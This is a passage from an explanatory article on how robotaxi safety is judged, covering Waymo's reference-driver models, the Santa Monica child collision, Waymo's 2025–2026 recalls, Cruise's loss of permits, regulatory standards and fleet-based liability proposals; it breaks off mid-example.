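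Scanlon and colleagues did publish scores, but for a much smaller set: 16 of the reconstructed Chandler crashes described earlier, in which another road user's action forced Waymo's software into an emergency response. The software avoided 12 of these collisions and NIEON avoided ten. Serious-injury risk fell by 93% with the software and 84% with NIEON. The two-crash difference is small, but the injury results are more consistent. In all six collisions that NIEON failed to avoid, the software had the lower injury risk, mainly because it reacted sooner.

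### The Santa Monica collision

After one of its cars hit a child in Santa Monica on January 23, 2026, Waymo publicly compared the car with a reference driver. It said the car hit the child at under 6 mph and estimated that an attentive human would have done so at about 14 mph. An impact at 14 mph carries more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph. Waymo did not name its model, but the description fits NIEON. The crash was the second in federal records in which a Waymo made contact with a child, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. Two cases are too few to give a useful crash rate for children, so the details of each crash matter more.

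The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, released a preliminary account in March. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) draws on video from the school's camera and the car's own. The Waymo had just dropped off a passenger at the school and was empty. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last of five cars queuing at a stop sign and crossed quickly between that car and a Chevrolet Suburban in front of it. She had minor injuries and did not need an ambulance.

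NTSB gives the Waymo's speed as 17 mph and confirms that it braked, but does not give an impact speed. The 6 and 14 mph figures therefore still come only from Waymo. NTSB's account was still marked preliminary in September 2026. NHTSA opened its own investigation in January, and neither agency appears to have published a finding on the cause.

The published braking values do allow a check on whether Waymo's figures are plausible. A car at 17 mph covers 7.6 metres per second. While NIEON's braking builds up, the car travels 2.0 metres and slows to 6.45 m/s. After that, slowing from speed v₁ to speed v₂ takes

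distance = (v₁² − v₂²) ÷ (2 × 8.3)

| Braking from 17 mph to | Distance from start of braking | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 14 mph | 2.1 m | 0.30 s |
| 6 mph | 4.1 m | 0.73 s |
| A standstill | 4.5 m | 1.05 s |

If the car braked the way the NIEON model driver does, it had been braking for about 4.1 metres when it hit the girl, and the model driver would have braked for only 2.1. At 17 mph, a car covers the difference in about a quarter of a second. Waymo is in effect claiming that its car began braking that much sooner than an attentive person would have, which is easy to believe of a computer.

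The calculation does not verify the 14 mph, which depends on how far away the car was when the girl came into view. Waymo did not disclose that distance. If it was 8 metres, Waymo's figures would mean that the car started braking after about 0.5 seconds and the model driver after about 0.8. At that distance, the Regulation 157 driver, who needs 1.15 seconds, would have hit her at the full 17 mph. That model is meant for motorways, not schools, but the example shows how much the verdict can depend on the choice of reference driver.

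### When the clock starts

The moment from which the response time is counted matters just as much. If NIEON's response time stayed the same but began 0.31 seconds earlier, the model driver would stop before reaching the girl, and the comparison would count against the car instead of in its favour.

Waymo said its car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge from behind the stopped vehicle. That moment is a natural point from which to time the reference driver's response, but in Engström and colleagues' theory, a response depends on what the driver already expects. A driver who sees a queue of cars outside a school at 8:30 a.m. might expect a child to step out, and would then need less evidence before braking. An analyst has to decide how much of that expectation to assume in the reference driver.

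Other conflicts have no obvious starting moment. Engström and colleagues describe a car approaching on a side road that the other driver can see long before it becomes a danger by failing to give way. *Benchmarking Driver Responses in Head-On Conflicts* (2026) makes the similar point that drivers tend to wait and see what an oncoming car will do, so a general reaction time measured in another kind of conflict can mislead.

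When Waymo judges one of its own crashes, its analysts choose the moment that largely determines the result. Automation could reduce that discretion. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) proposes calculating surprise from how far a road user's behavior departs from a model's prediction. In June 2026, Waymo introduced a new reference driver, ReD, that needs no human annotation (Waymo, 2026). ReD repeatedly predicts what others might do and replans when its current plan looks bad enough.

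Such a model still depends on people's choices. In *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2026), who developed the method behind ReD, tuned the model's settings by hand and specified which traffic norms the simulated driver expects others to follow in each scenario. The model reproduced human behaviour well, including in a third scenario they had not used for tuning. But all three scenarios involved only vehicles, so they are little guide to how a person responds to a child stepping out from between parked cars.

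### Whether the car should already have been slower

NIEON models a driver's response only after a conflict has begun. It starts with the speed and position of the car under test, so in Santa Monica the model driver was also going 17 mph. The comparison therefore leaves out how the car was driven before the conflict, which federal investigators are asking about. NHTSA says in *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) that it will examine whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" near a school at drop-off time, including its speed.

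The crash happened where the limit was 25 mph, about 40 feet (12 metres) beyond the end of a 15 mph zone. Braking distance depends on the square of speed, so slowing from 17 mph to 6 takes about as much road as stopping from 15.9 mph (17² − 6² ≈ 15.9²). If the car had been doing 15 mph and braked just as hard from the same spot, it would have stopped roughly half a metre short of the point of contact.

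This means that both of Waymo's figures could be right and a slightly more cautious driver could still have avoided the collision. It does not show that the car was speeding, because NTSB has not said how fast the car was going inside the 15 mph zone, and it could have gained the extra 2 mph after leaving.

Assuming that the reference driver starts at the car's speed can also make the human's result look too good. If the reference driver had been travelling at the 25 mph limit and had taken more than 0.6 seconds to react, they would have hit the girl at 25 mph, before any braking began. Waymo's car may deserve credit for driving well below the limit, but the comparison doesn't reflect this because NIEON assumes the same speed for the reference driver.

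Much of safe driving happens before an emergency. Scanlon and colleagues simulated 36 fatal crashes that another road user started and the responding driver had some chance of avoiding. In 20 of them, Waymo's software avoided the collision through ordinary driving, such as slowing early, without needing an emergency manoeuvre. NIEON was useful only for the other 16. ReD can also simulate a driver who anticipates trouble, so it could eventually help to answer NHTSA's question. First, somebody would have to test it against how careful people drive past schools.

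### An ideal driver or a typical one

NIEON represents a driver who is never distracted by a phone or a shop window. Scanlon and colleagues rate its response to a conflict as better than the average driver's, which in turn is probably better than the responses in their fatal crashes. Waymo can make the model more or less demanding by changing the intercept in the response-time formula, much like choosing a faster or slower percentile of drivers. Kusano and colleagues used a stricter setting for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for those with vehicles.

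In Santa Monica this choice makes little difference, because a driver who never braked would have hit the girl at 17 mph, only 3 mph faster than Waymo's attentive driver. But a different starting moment or a different earlier speed could change the outcome from a collision to none.

The choice of reference driver matters more when an attentive driver would have avoided the crash and a distracted one would not. A typical driver is the right comparison for estimating how many crashes a fleet prevents, because that is who would otherwise be driving. For judging conduct in a single crash, comparison with an attentive driver is fairer to the person who was hit. Few people would excuse a robotaxi for failing to see a cyclist on the grounds that many human drivers are looking at their phones. Courts use their own standard, the reasonable driver, which need not match any of these models.

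### What outsiders can check

Waymo says the model behind the 14 mph figure is peer-reviewed. Peer review can assess the method, but it does not show whether the company entered the right numbers for a particular crash. To repeat the Santa Monica calculation, an outsider would need the car's position and speed over time, the moment the girl became visible, and the model's response time. Of these, Waymo's post gives only the car's initial speed.

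The school's camera is valuable because it gives investigators a record the company did not make. Waymo has released ReD's research code under a licence that allows non-commercial use, including benchmarking, so academics can examine how the model behaves, but they would still need the logs to apply it to a real crash. A company that publishes a favourable reference-driver result could reasonably be expected to publish the inputs too, with faces and number plates removed.

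### From single events to a total

The results for many events can be added up, which turns a tool for judging one crash into a measure of overall risk. Op den Camp and de Gelder describe the calculation:

expected harm = Σ (how often a situation arises × chance of a crash in it × severity of the crash)

Doing this for both the system and the reference driver, then dividing one by the other, gives a relative risk. Here is an invented example in which all crashes are equally severe:

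| Situation | Times per million miles | Car crashes | Reference driver crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian steps out from behind a parked car | 20 | 1% | 2% |
| Oncoming car turns across the lane | 10 | 3% | 2% |

The car would have 0.5 crashes per million miles and the reference driver 0.6, a relative risk of 0.83. The car would be safer overall but worse when somebody turns across its path. It would fail Waymo's tests, which require a pass in each group of scenarios. The scenarios aren't weighted by how often they occur, so a pass can't be converted into a crash rate.

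The choice of events can also bias the total. Replaying only the car's actual crashes leaves out the ones it prevented, so the car can at best tie with the reference driver on the number of collisions. By Waymo's account, it did tie in Santa Monica. Waymo's tests avoid this problem because they start from conflicts rather than crashes.

Adding up emergency responses also misses mistakes the car makes by itself. When Waymo's cars drove into freeway work zones, for example, NIEON would have followed each car's path and started its own driving only when the car was about to hit something there.

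## How regulators use overall risk and single failures

### What one crash can reveal

One crash hardly changes a large fleet's crash rate, but it can greatly raise the probability that every car in the fleet has the same fault. Suppose a fleet has had 160 injury crashes in 200 million miles, or 0.80 per million. Soon after a software update, one of its cars drives into a parked fire engine in clear daylight, and the crash rate rises to 0.805.

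Before the crash, the company's engineers saw a 1% chance that the update had made the cars bad at recognising parked fire engines. If it had, they would expect a 90% chance of a crash like this within a month. If it hadn't, a damaged sensor or a freak reflection could still cause one, but the chance would be only 5%. Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating a probability on new evidence, multiplies the odds of the fault by the ratio of those two chances:

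odds after the crash = (0.01 ÷ 0.99) × (0.90 ÷ 0.05) ≈ 0.18

Odds of 0.18 correspond to a probability of about 15%. A second such crash the following month would raise that probability to 77%, while the fleet's overall rate would be only about 1% higher than before.

The result depends on the kind of crash. If another driver had rear-ended a robotaxi waiting at a red light, the crash would have been about as likely with the fault as without it, and the probability of a fault would have stayed at 1%. A failure that nobody expects from a working system is strong evidence of a fault, even though it is weak evidence about the system's average safety.

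NHTSA reasoned similarly, though without a calculation, when it opened an investigation in October 2025. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) lists one event, a media report that a Waymo in Atlanta stopped for a school bus and then drove around it near children who were getting off. Waymo's cars had passed 100 million miles that July and were adding about two million a week. Given that mileage and its discussions with Waymo, the agency judged it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened.

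Other cars did turn out to have the same fault. Waymo later linked 12 traffic citations to it, although all of them came after the Atlanta event. A regulator watching only the crash rate would have missed the fault, because none of these cars hit anyone.

### What approval rules require

The best-known aggregate rule is positive risk balance, which the German government's ethics commission proposed in 2017 as a condition for licensing automated systems. The commission also held that if the balance is positive, unavoidable remaining risks are no reason to keep the technology off the road. The guidelines themselves are advisory and have never been law.

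Germany's binding rules are less consistent. Nolte and colleagues found that the 2022 regulation on approving driverless vehicles contains at least three standards. One provision allows the level of risk typical of local traffic. Another requires tests showing that the vehicle is safer than human-driven ones. A third requires the authority to revoke a permit if it cannot rule out danger to life and limb, a standard that no vehicle on a public road could meet. The road traffic act also requires driverless vehicles to be capable of obeying traffic rules. Read literally, this requirement could make a company lose its permit after one violation, however good its record.

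EU Regulation 2022/1426, in force since 2022, covers vehicles that drive themselves without a supervising person. It treats a risk as unreasonable if it is higher than that of a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle in the same operating domain. It also gives an indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours, but a manufacturer can use another measure if it can justify the choice.

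At 25 miles per hour, the speed that Kalra and Paddock assumed, the European figure of one death per ten million hours equals 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles, compared with 1.09 on American roads in 2013. A fleet would have to drive 30 million hours, or 750 million miles, without a death to show with 95% confidence that it met the European figure. That is nearly three times the distance Waymo had driven without a human driver by mid-2026, so no manufacturer could supply such a record before its first approval.

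UN Regulation 157 uses a similar human benchmark for Level 3 motorway systems. Its ban on foreseeable and preventable collisions applies to each collision, so an excellent average record would not excuse one. Nolte and colleagues point out that the UN rule, unlike the EU regulation, does not require the comparison with human drivers to be made within the system's own operating domain. A manufacturer could therefore try to compare a motorway system with human driving on more dangerous roads.

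The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles with two aims. Authorised vehicles must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and Britain's roads must be safer with them than without them. A fleet that outperformed the average driver could meet the second aim and fail the first, because that average includes drunk drivers. The Act treats legality separately from safety. A vehicle travels "legally" if its risk of committing a traffic infraction is acceptably low, so one infraction need not disqualify it. The Act also provides for inspectors who look for the causes of individual incidents without assigning blame. The government plans to introduce the full authorisation scheme in the second half of 2027. Until then, the careful-driver standard is an instruction to the people writing the rules, and no fleet has passed it as a test.

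The UN has also drafted a global regulation for automated driving of all kinds. A UN working party approved the draft in January 2026 and sent it to the main vehicle-rules forum for a vote in June. The draft requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. It also requires an audit of how the company manages safety and monitoring once the cars are on the road. Its benchmark is again a competent and careful human driver. UN regulations take effect at least six months after countries receive formal notice, so this one could not have been in force by early December 2026.

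The United States has no federal approval test for automated vehicles. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, none of which measures how well a computer drives. NHTSA's AV STEP proposal of January 2025 would create a voluntary programme in which independent assessors review a company's safety processes. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, a House bill, would require companies to prepare a safety case, but neither proposal would set a maximum crash rate.

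American states fill part of the gap. California requires manufacturers to test with a safety driver and then without one before they can apply to deploy. Each phase must cover 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones, according to *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* (Fredly, 2026). At the human rate in the Insurance Institute's study, an average driver would have about 0.2 police-reported crashes in 50,000 miles. A clean record over that distance shows that the system basically works, but gives almost no evidence of whether it is safer than people.

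| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Kind of evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| German ethics commission (2017) | Advice only | Aggregate |
| German driverless vehicle rules (2021–22) | In force | Both, inconsistently |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | In force | Both, with an indicative death rate |
| UN Regulation 157 | In force, Level 3 motorway systems | Both |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Passed, full scheme planned for 2027 | Both |
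| UN global regulation | Not yet in force | Both |
| US federal proposals | Not law | Mostly the company's processes and arguments |
| California permits | In force | Mostly testing and the company's case |

Most of these rules use a careful driver as the benchmark, but none fully explains how to apply it. "At least as safe as a careful driver" could mean having no more crashes than careful people would over the same distance. It could also mean doing at least as well as a careful person in each situation. A car that prevents 95 crashes but causes five that a careful person would have avoided might meet the first standard but would fail the second.

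Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, explain why a regulator will rarely have proof of either when it has to decide. (Wagner here is the engineer Michael Wagner, not the law professor.) They imagine a developer with ten billion miles of simulation, 100 million miles of recorded road data to feed it, and ten million miles of road testing to check it. Even that developer could miss many rare dangers. If there are 100 kinds of dangerous event, and each happens on average once in 100 million miles, the recorded data would probably contain no example of about 37 of them. Deployed cars would then meet one of those 37 about every 2.7 million miles, which for Waymo in late 2025 would have been more than once every two weeks.

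Koopman and Wagner would let a regulator approve a system on a reasonable expectation that it is safe enough, provided that the company follows good engineering practice, has a sound safety culture and commits to learning from use. They would have the company respond to every incident, including near misses, without waiting for a clear trend in crashes. This is a sensible exchange, but a company approved on incomplete evidence cannot later dismiss a single failure by pointing to its average, because its promise to act on such failures was part of the case for approval.

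### Why recalls concern a particular fault

US recall law requires a manufacturer that finds any "defect related to motor vehicle safety" to report it and provide a remedy. The statute does not let the manufacturer offset the defect against crashes that the product prevents elsewhere.

Two federal appeals court decisions about General Motors established how much evidence the government needs. In 1975, in a case about broken truck wheels, the court held that a vehicle has a defect if it is subject to a significant number of failures in normal use. "Significant" meant only more than trivial, and depended on factors such as the part's importance and how often comparable parts failed. In 1977 the same court considered a steering part that could snap in old Cadillacs. The company argued that the failures mostly happened at low speed and had hurt few people. The court found the risk unreasonable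 anyway, because future steering failures could badly hurt drivers.

The rate that matters in recall law is how often a particular failure happens, weighed against how bad it could be. This makes sense because a recall usually repairs the product and leaves it in use, so the regulator is choosing between a car with the fault and the same car without it. Whether human drivers are more dangerous than both doesn't affect that choice.

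### Teslas and parked emergency vehicles

In August 2021 NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Autopilot after identifying 11 crashes since 2018 at places where emergency vehicles had stopped. The crashes injured 17 people and killed one. Most happened after dark, at scenes marked with warnings such as flashing lights, flares or cones. By June 2022 the agency had found 16 such crashes and moved to a more detailed analysis covering about 830,000 cars.

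Those 16 crashes would be only around 2% of the crashes in Tesla's overall Autopilot record. The company had reported more than three billion miles on Autopilot by 2020. At the average rate in the safety reports that Goodall studied, that distance would include about 830 crashes. The 16 were useful to investigators because they happened in such similar circumstances.

The similarity led NHTSA to a broader problem. When it closed the analysis in April 2024, it had reviewed 956 crashes and found at least 13 fatal ones in which drivers had apparently misused the system in foreseeable ways. It concluded that Autopilot was too permissive and did too little to keep drivers attentive. The agency compared Autopilot with rival Level 2 systems rather than with average human drivers, and found the rival systems better designed in this respect.

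Tesla had already recalled about two million cars in December 2023 and added more warnings for inattentive drivers. NHTSA immediately opened another inquiry into whether the fix was adequate, because drivers of updated cars were still crashing.

### Waymo's recalls in 2025 and 2026

Waymo issued six recalls in these two years, and the number of events behind each was small:

| Recall | Fault | Vehicles | Events | Response |
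|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Hitting gates, chains and similar barriers | 1,212 | 16 collisions | New software |
| December 2025 | Setting off again past stopped school buses | 3,067 | 12 citations | New software |
| May 2026 | Slowing but not stopping for floodwater on faster roads | 3,791 | 1 | Limits on where and when cars drive |
| June 2026 | Entering freeway construction zones | 3,871 | 13 | Freeway pause, then new software |
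| November 2026 | Driving in closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | 11 | Freeway rides stopped |
| November 2026 | Mishandling police hand signals | 4,488 | 1 collision | New software |

The recalls were based on 54 events, and the filings and news reports describe only 17 of them as collisions. Waymo has driven so many miles that these events would have almost no effect on its rate of injury crashes.

Waymo issued the barrier recall at the end of a long process. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls 1,200 Self-Driving Vehicles After Minor Collisions* (2025) places the 16 collisions between 2022 and late 2024 and reports no injuries. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* covers only software released before November 7, 2024, so Waymo had apparently corrected the fault about six months before it issued the recall.

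**School buses.** In a report to NHTSA, Waymo traced its cars' school bus fault to one software release, dated August 20, 2025. The cars already had features to keep them from blocking buses. The new release changed how they predicted other road users' behavior, and the software in some cars then wrongly determined that the car was in a school bus's way and should move. This is a documented case of an update breaking something that had worked in a commercial fleet. Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September and recorded the first known failure on September 22.

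Waymo decided on October 30 to send out a correction ahead of its normal schedule, and every affected car had it by November 17. The company's safety board then looked at how often human drivers illegally pass school buses, and on December 2 it still decided to record the fault through a recall.

Federal investigations have continued since the correction. The NTSB is investigating incidents in Austin on January 12 and 14, 2026, the second involving a bus on a special-needs route. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the Austin school district documented 19 violations and Atlanta's schools another six. In one Austin case, a Waymo stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing. NHTSA's new inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports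 that Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026. That is encouraging, but that period includes the summer holidays, and a car can pass a bus illegally without being cited.

A single drive into floodwater was enough to prompt a Waymo recall. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that Waymo restricted its service the same day, using weather controls and map changes, and decided on a recall four days later. The car had detected the danger and driven into it anyway, so there was no reason to suppose that another car with the same software would have stopped.

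After the construction-zone incidents of April and May, Waymo began restoring freeway rides on June 25, according to its report to NHTSA. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better and slow down in them. TNW's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* noted that Waymo was advertising a thirteenfold reduction in serious-injury crashes at the time, and argued that a car that cannot reliably detect cones and closure signs was not ready for freeways. The two points are compatible because Waymo's good record came from other roads. Its published comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways.

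The problem returned that autumn. Rivers reports eight incidents in closed lanes between October 1 and November 6. According to Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, Waymo then updated its software to reduce the cars' exposure to such lanes, but three more cars drove into a closed lane on November 9. These later events made a fault more probable, as the second event did in the Bayesian example, and also made it less probable that Waymo had understood the fault.

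The hand-signal recall followed a single collision. A Waymo was following an officer's directions when something temporarily hid the officer from view, Claims Journal reports. Waymo completed the update for this recall on November 6, two weeks before it filed the recall.

NHTSA will also investigate a single event before anyone knows whether it is part of a pattern, as it did with the Atlanta school bus and again after a Waymo struck a child in Santa Monica. It needs only a reasonable suspicion to open an investigation, whereas a recall requires a fault that someone can describe. The low threshold for investigating places little burden on the public and lets the agency find out whether an event was isolated.

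### How Cruise lost its permits

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car braked but hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits on October 24. The suspension covered both its permit to deploy and its permit to test without a human operator, according to a California State Assembly document. In August, the DMV had already asked Cruise to halve its fleet after one of its cars collided with a fire engine.

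The crash by itself supported part of the DMV's decision. An attentive person might also have hit the woman, since she landed in front of the car, but few people would have driven off without checking where she was. Every Cruise car was programmed to respond to a collision in the same way, and Cruise recalled 950 cars the following month to change that response.

The DMV's other ground was that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The DMV said that Cruise had shown its officials video of the crash only up to the first stop, and that they had learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise disputed this. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that Cruise employees had tried to show the full video but had internet trouble, and that they had not mentioned the dragging to the officials. Cruise later paid penalties to NHTSA and federal prosecutors over reports that left out the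 dragging. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024.

Cruise probably lost its driverless permits, rather than facing only a restriction, because of what it told regulators. Regulators depend on a company for mileage, video and an account of what the software did. Regulators who cannot trust a company to volunteer the worst fact about one crash cannot rely on its overall safety figures either.

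### The freeway bar of November 2026

On November 11, 2026, California's DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" from cars repeatedly entering active construction zones. ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) reports that three Waymos had recently entered a construction zone on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and another had tried to pass highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic on Interstate 280. The DMV said the Burlingame incident happened despite earlier restrictions and corrective actions. Waymo said neither incident caused a collision or injury.

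According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, the agency added only a freeway restriction to Waymo's deployment permit and left service on other streets alone. To return to freeways, Waymo must show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. The company then stopped freeway rides in its other markets too, which California could not have ordered.

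Cruise lost far more after one crash than Waymo did after a string of incidents, but Cruise's car had badly injured someone, and its fault could have appeared on any street. Waymo's fault was dangerous mainly on freeways, where construction workers have no protection from fast-moving cars, so waiting for an injury to confirm the danger would have been a mistake. Waymo's low crash rate on city streets was a good reason to let it keep driving there, but it had little bearing on whether its cars were safe near road crews.

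### Notices for single violations

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo after an illegal U-turn but couldn't issue a ticket because the car had no driver. The California DMV adopted new regulations on April 28, 2026 (*New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). From July, an officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law can issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer, which must report the notice to the DMV within 72 hours.

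Emergency officials can also direct a company to move its cars out of an area, or keep them away, within two minutes. A company that doesn't comply may face permit restrictions or suspension, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*.

Each notice records a judgement about one event, but many notices together can show a pattern. Traffic violations are much more common than crashes, so a fault shared by many cars should show up in the notices sooner than in the crash rate. The DMV could also divide the notices by each company's mileage and track the rate from one software release to the next. But the count will depend on where police are looking, and a robotaxi covered in sensors is easier to spot than an ordinary car. Comparing one company's releases is therefore more reliable than comparing robotaxis with human drivers.

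### The cost of taking cars off the road

Taking robotaxis out of service can lead to deaths if passengers travel in cars with human drivers instead. Waymo drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, or 17 million a month. By Waymo's own figures, human drivers have 3.1 more injury crashes per million miles than its cars do. If people had driven all of Waymo's miles for a month, there would have been about 52 more injury crashes. No fault in the six recalls is known to have caused nearly that much harm.

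This is a serious objection to a full suspension, though the figure is on the high side because some passengers would have walked, taken a train or stayed at home. The objection is weaker against the freeway ban, since nobody has published a comparison that shows whether Waymo is safer than human drivers on freeways. The ban could still add risk, because some trips will move to city streets, where human drivers, at least, crash about twice as often per mile as on freeways.

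Loss of service is hardly an objection to recalls, because a company can correct a fault without withdrawing its cars. Three of Waymo's six recalls required only new software. The other three limited where or when the cars could drive, and none took the whole fleet off the road. In the school-bus case, Waymo had updated every car before it filed the recall, so passengers lost no rides because of the filing.

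However, continued operation depends on the corrections working. Waymo's construction-zone fix did not keep its cars out of closed lanes, and most of the recorded school-bus violations came after the company's fix for them. When a correction fails, a regulator can reasonably narrow the operating domain until the company shows that the next correction works, as California did.

A full suspension needs a stronger justification, such as evidence that a fault is likely to cause more harm than the human driving that would replace the cars. Suspension can also be justified when the regulator can no longer trust the company's reports, because then nobody outside the company can estimate the harm from suspending the cars or from leaving them on the road. The DMV was in that position with Cruise, whose safety advantage over human drivers was also far less well established than Waymo's is now.

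## Liability decided by the fleet's record

A fleet's record can also determine who pays after a crash. Marchant and Lindor (2012) expected American law to deal harshly with a manufacturer that replaced a conventional car with a riskier automated one. They warned that liability would remain an important and possibly limiting problem even if automated cars had fewer or milder accidents. In 2017 Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, proposed a way to remove most of that problem. Under his proposal, a court would judge the crash of a properly working car by how the whole fleet performs, regardless of what happened in that crash.

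### One driver for the whole fleet

Geistfeld reasons that because one operating system drives every car in a fleet, the fleet in effect has a single driver. A court can ask what a human driver did wrong on the day of a crash, but when an automated car crashes without malfunctioning, any other car in the fleet would have driven the same way. He therefore thinks the only sensible evidence is how the system performs overall.

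In *Where Tech Meets Tort*, a survey of Geistfeld's approach, Pankey (2023) reports that scholars generally agree the manufacturer is responsible for an automated car's driving, and that some leading carmakers have already accepted liability for crashes their automated cars cause. An injured person can then claim that the car had a manufacturing defect, a design defect or inadequate warnings. Geistfeld concentrates on the last two because carmakers already control manufacturing defects through quality checks.

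The manufacturer meets its design duty if data gathered before the car goes on sale are enough to show that the fleet is at least twice as safe as conventional vehicles. It meets its duty to warn by telling buyers that a properly working car will still sometimes crash, and how large that risk is. Geistfeld would express the risk as an insurance premium. Because the whole fleet drives the same way, insurers can use its record to set a yearly, risk-adjusted premium, which the manufacturer discloses before the sale. If one model costs $400 a year to insure and another $900, a buyer can compare their risks without studying crash data.

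The premium works better as a warning for private owners than for robotaxi passengers, who don't buy insurance for the car. Pedestrians never see the premium. It can also include the cost of repairing expensive sensors, which is unrelated to how often the car hurts people.

Geistfeld proposed two federal regulations, one on testing before sale and one on disclosing the risk, so that these standards would not be left to the courts of 50 states. Most states use the risk-utility test for design, but some still judge it by the safety consumers expect. A company that complied with the regulations would also meet its duties under most states' law, and the regulations would override the same claims in the remaining states. Pankey describes a supplement to the testing rule that would require companies to update cars after sale when a safety or cybersecurity problem appears. In her example, an automated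 Lexus hits a black cat on a black road, a situation that testing had not covered, and the company then sends every car an update that helps it detect a black cat in those conditions.

Without such regulations, a court that wanted to adopt Geistfeld's approach today would have to decide for itself what testing is enough.

### Why twice as safe

The threshold works as a safe harbour. A fleet that reaches it has met the design duty. A fleet that is only 1.5 times as safe as conventional vehicles is not automatically defective, but its maker would have to defend the design in the ordinary way.

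No existing rule of tort law requires a factor of two, but it fits two familiar ideas. One is the standard of proof in civil cases, under which a claim must be more likely true than not. Suppose human drivers would have injured 100 people. If the fleet injures no more than 50 people over the same distance, at least 50 of those 100 must have escaped injury. Each of the 100 was therefore at least as likely as not to be better off with the fleet, even if it also injured some people whom human drivers would not have injured.

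The other idea is reasonable care. According to official figures that Kalra and Paddock cite, removing crashes linked to alcohol, distraction or fatigue could roughly halve the human crash rate. A fleet twice as safe as the average driver would then be about as safe as a sober, alert one, which is roughly the standard negligence law already applies to people. This makes the threshold easier to defend than requiring machines only to beat the average. However, a different estimate of distracted driving would change the factor of two.

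Waymo's overall record meets this standard, since the Insurance Institute's interval for its relative risk runs from 0.25 to 0.40, entirely below 0.5. Phoenix also meets it on its own, but San Francisco and Los Angeles do not, because their intervals extend to 0.96 and 0.63. Austin's interval is too wide to support a conclusion. Geistfeld's argument concerns the fleet, which favours pooling the cities. An injured San Franciscan could reply that the cars were designed to drive in San Francisco too, and that their record on Phoenix's wide streets doesn't show how well they drive there.

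### The claims that survive

Geistfeld's proposal would not give manufacturers complete immunity. They would remain liable for:

- **Hardware that fails**, such as a broken sensor or brake, under strict liability.
- **Malfunctions of the operating system**, whether they come from a programming error or from hackers. Strict liability applies to both, with a caveat for hacking.
- **An unreasonably unsafe design or inadequate warnings**, under ordinary product liability.
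- **Treating bystanders worse than customers** in the design of the car or its software, which is negligence.
- **Breaking the federal regulations**, which would count as negligence in itself.

The bystander claim answers part of the objection about risk transfer. The fleet in Koopman's thought experiment, whose only victims are children in crosswalks, is four times as safe as today's traffic and would easily pass the design test. The children's families could still sue if they could prove that the designers had given less weight to people outside the car. That might be hard to prove if the network had learned to drive that way without anyone choosing that outcome.

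A larger difficulty is deciding when a learned system has malfunctioned. NYU Law, in its account of Geistfeld's article, distinguishes crashes in which the operating system malfunctions from crashes in which it functions as designed. The manufacturer is strictly liable for the first kind, but the fleet's record can protect it from liability for the second, so a great deal of money depends on how a crash is classified.

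In hand-written software, correct behaviour is fairly easy to distinguish from an error. Lerch (2023), in *All Agents Created Equal?*, explains that engineers call a program correct if its behaviour matches its specification, the description of what it is supposed to do. A program that sorts a list in the wrong order therefore has an error. But nobody writes a specification detailed enough to cover every scene a driving network might encounter. Waymo wanted its cars to stop for gates and chains, but when some of them didn't, the network was running exactly as training had produced it.

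Geistfeld's fleet test never applies if every undesirable action counts as a malfunction, but it covers almost every driving mistake if a network malfunctions only when a computer fails to run it properly. A workable rule might count a failure as a malfunction when it breaks a requirement the company had already set, such as staying stopped for a school bus with flashing lights. A child injured because a car broke that requirement would have a good argument for strict liability. The fleet test would be better suited to a car that misjudged another driver's unusual swerve.

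### Wagner and the best algorithm on the market

Gerhard Wagner, a law professor in Berlin, reached a similar position from German and European law. He proposes a system-oriented concept of defect, under which a system is defective if it causes too many accidents overall. It does not matter whether a human driver would have avoided a particular accident, because people and machines fail in different situations. It also does not matter whether another company's algorithm would have avoided it.

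The second exclusion sounds odd until one compares two real competitors. Suppose two fleets drive the same distance, over which human drivers would have had 50 crashes:

| Crashes with | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Parked vehicles at night | 8 | 2 |
| Cyclists at junctions | 2 | 8 |
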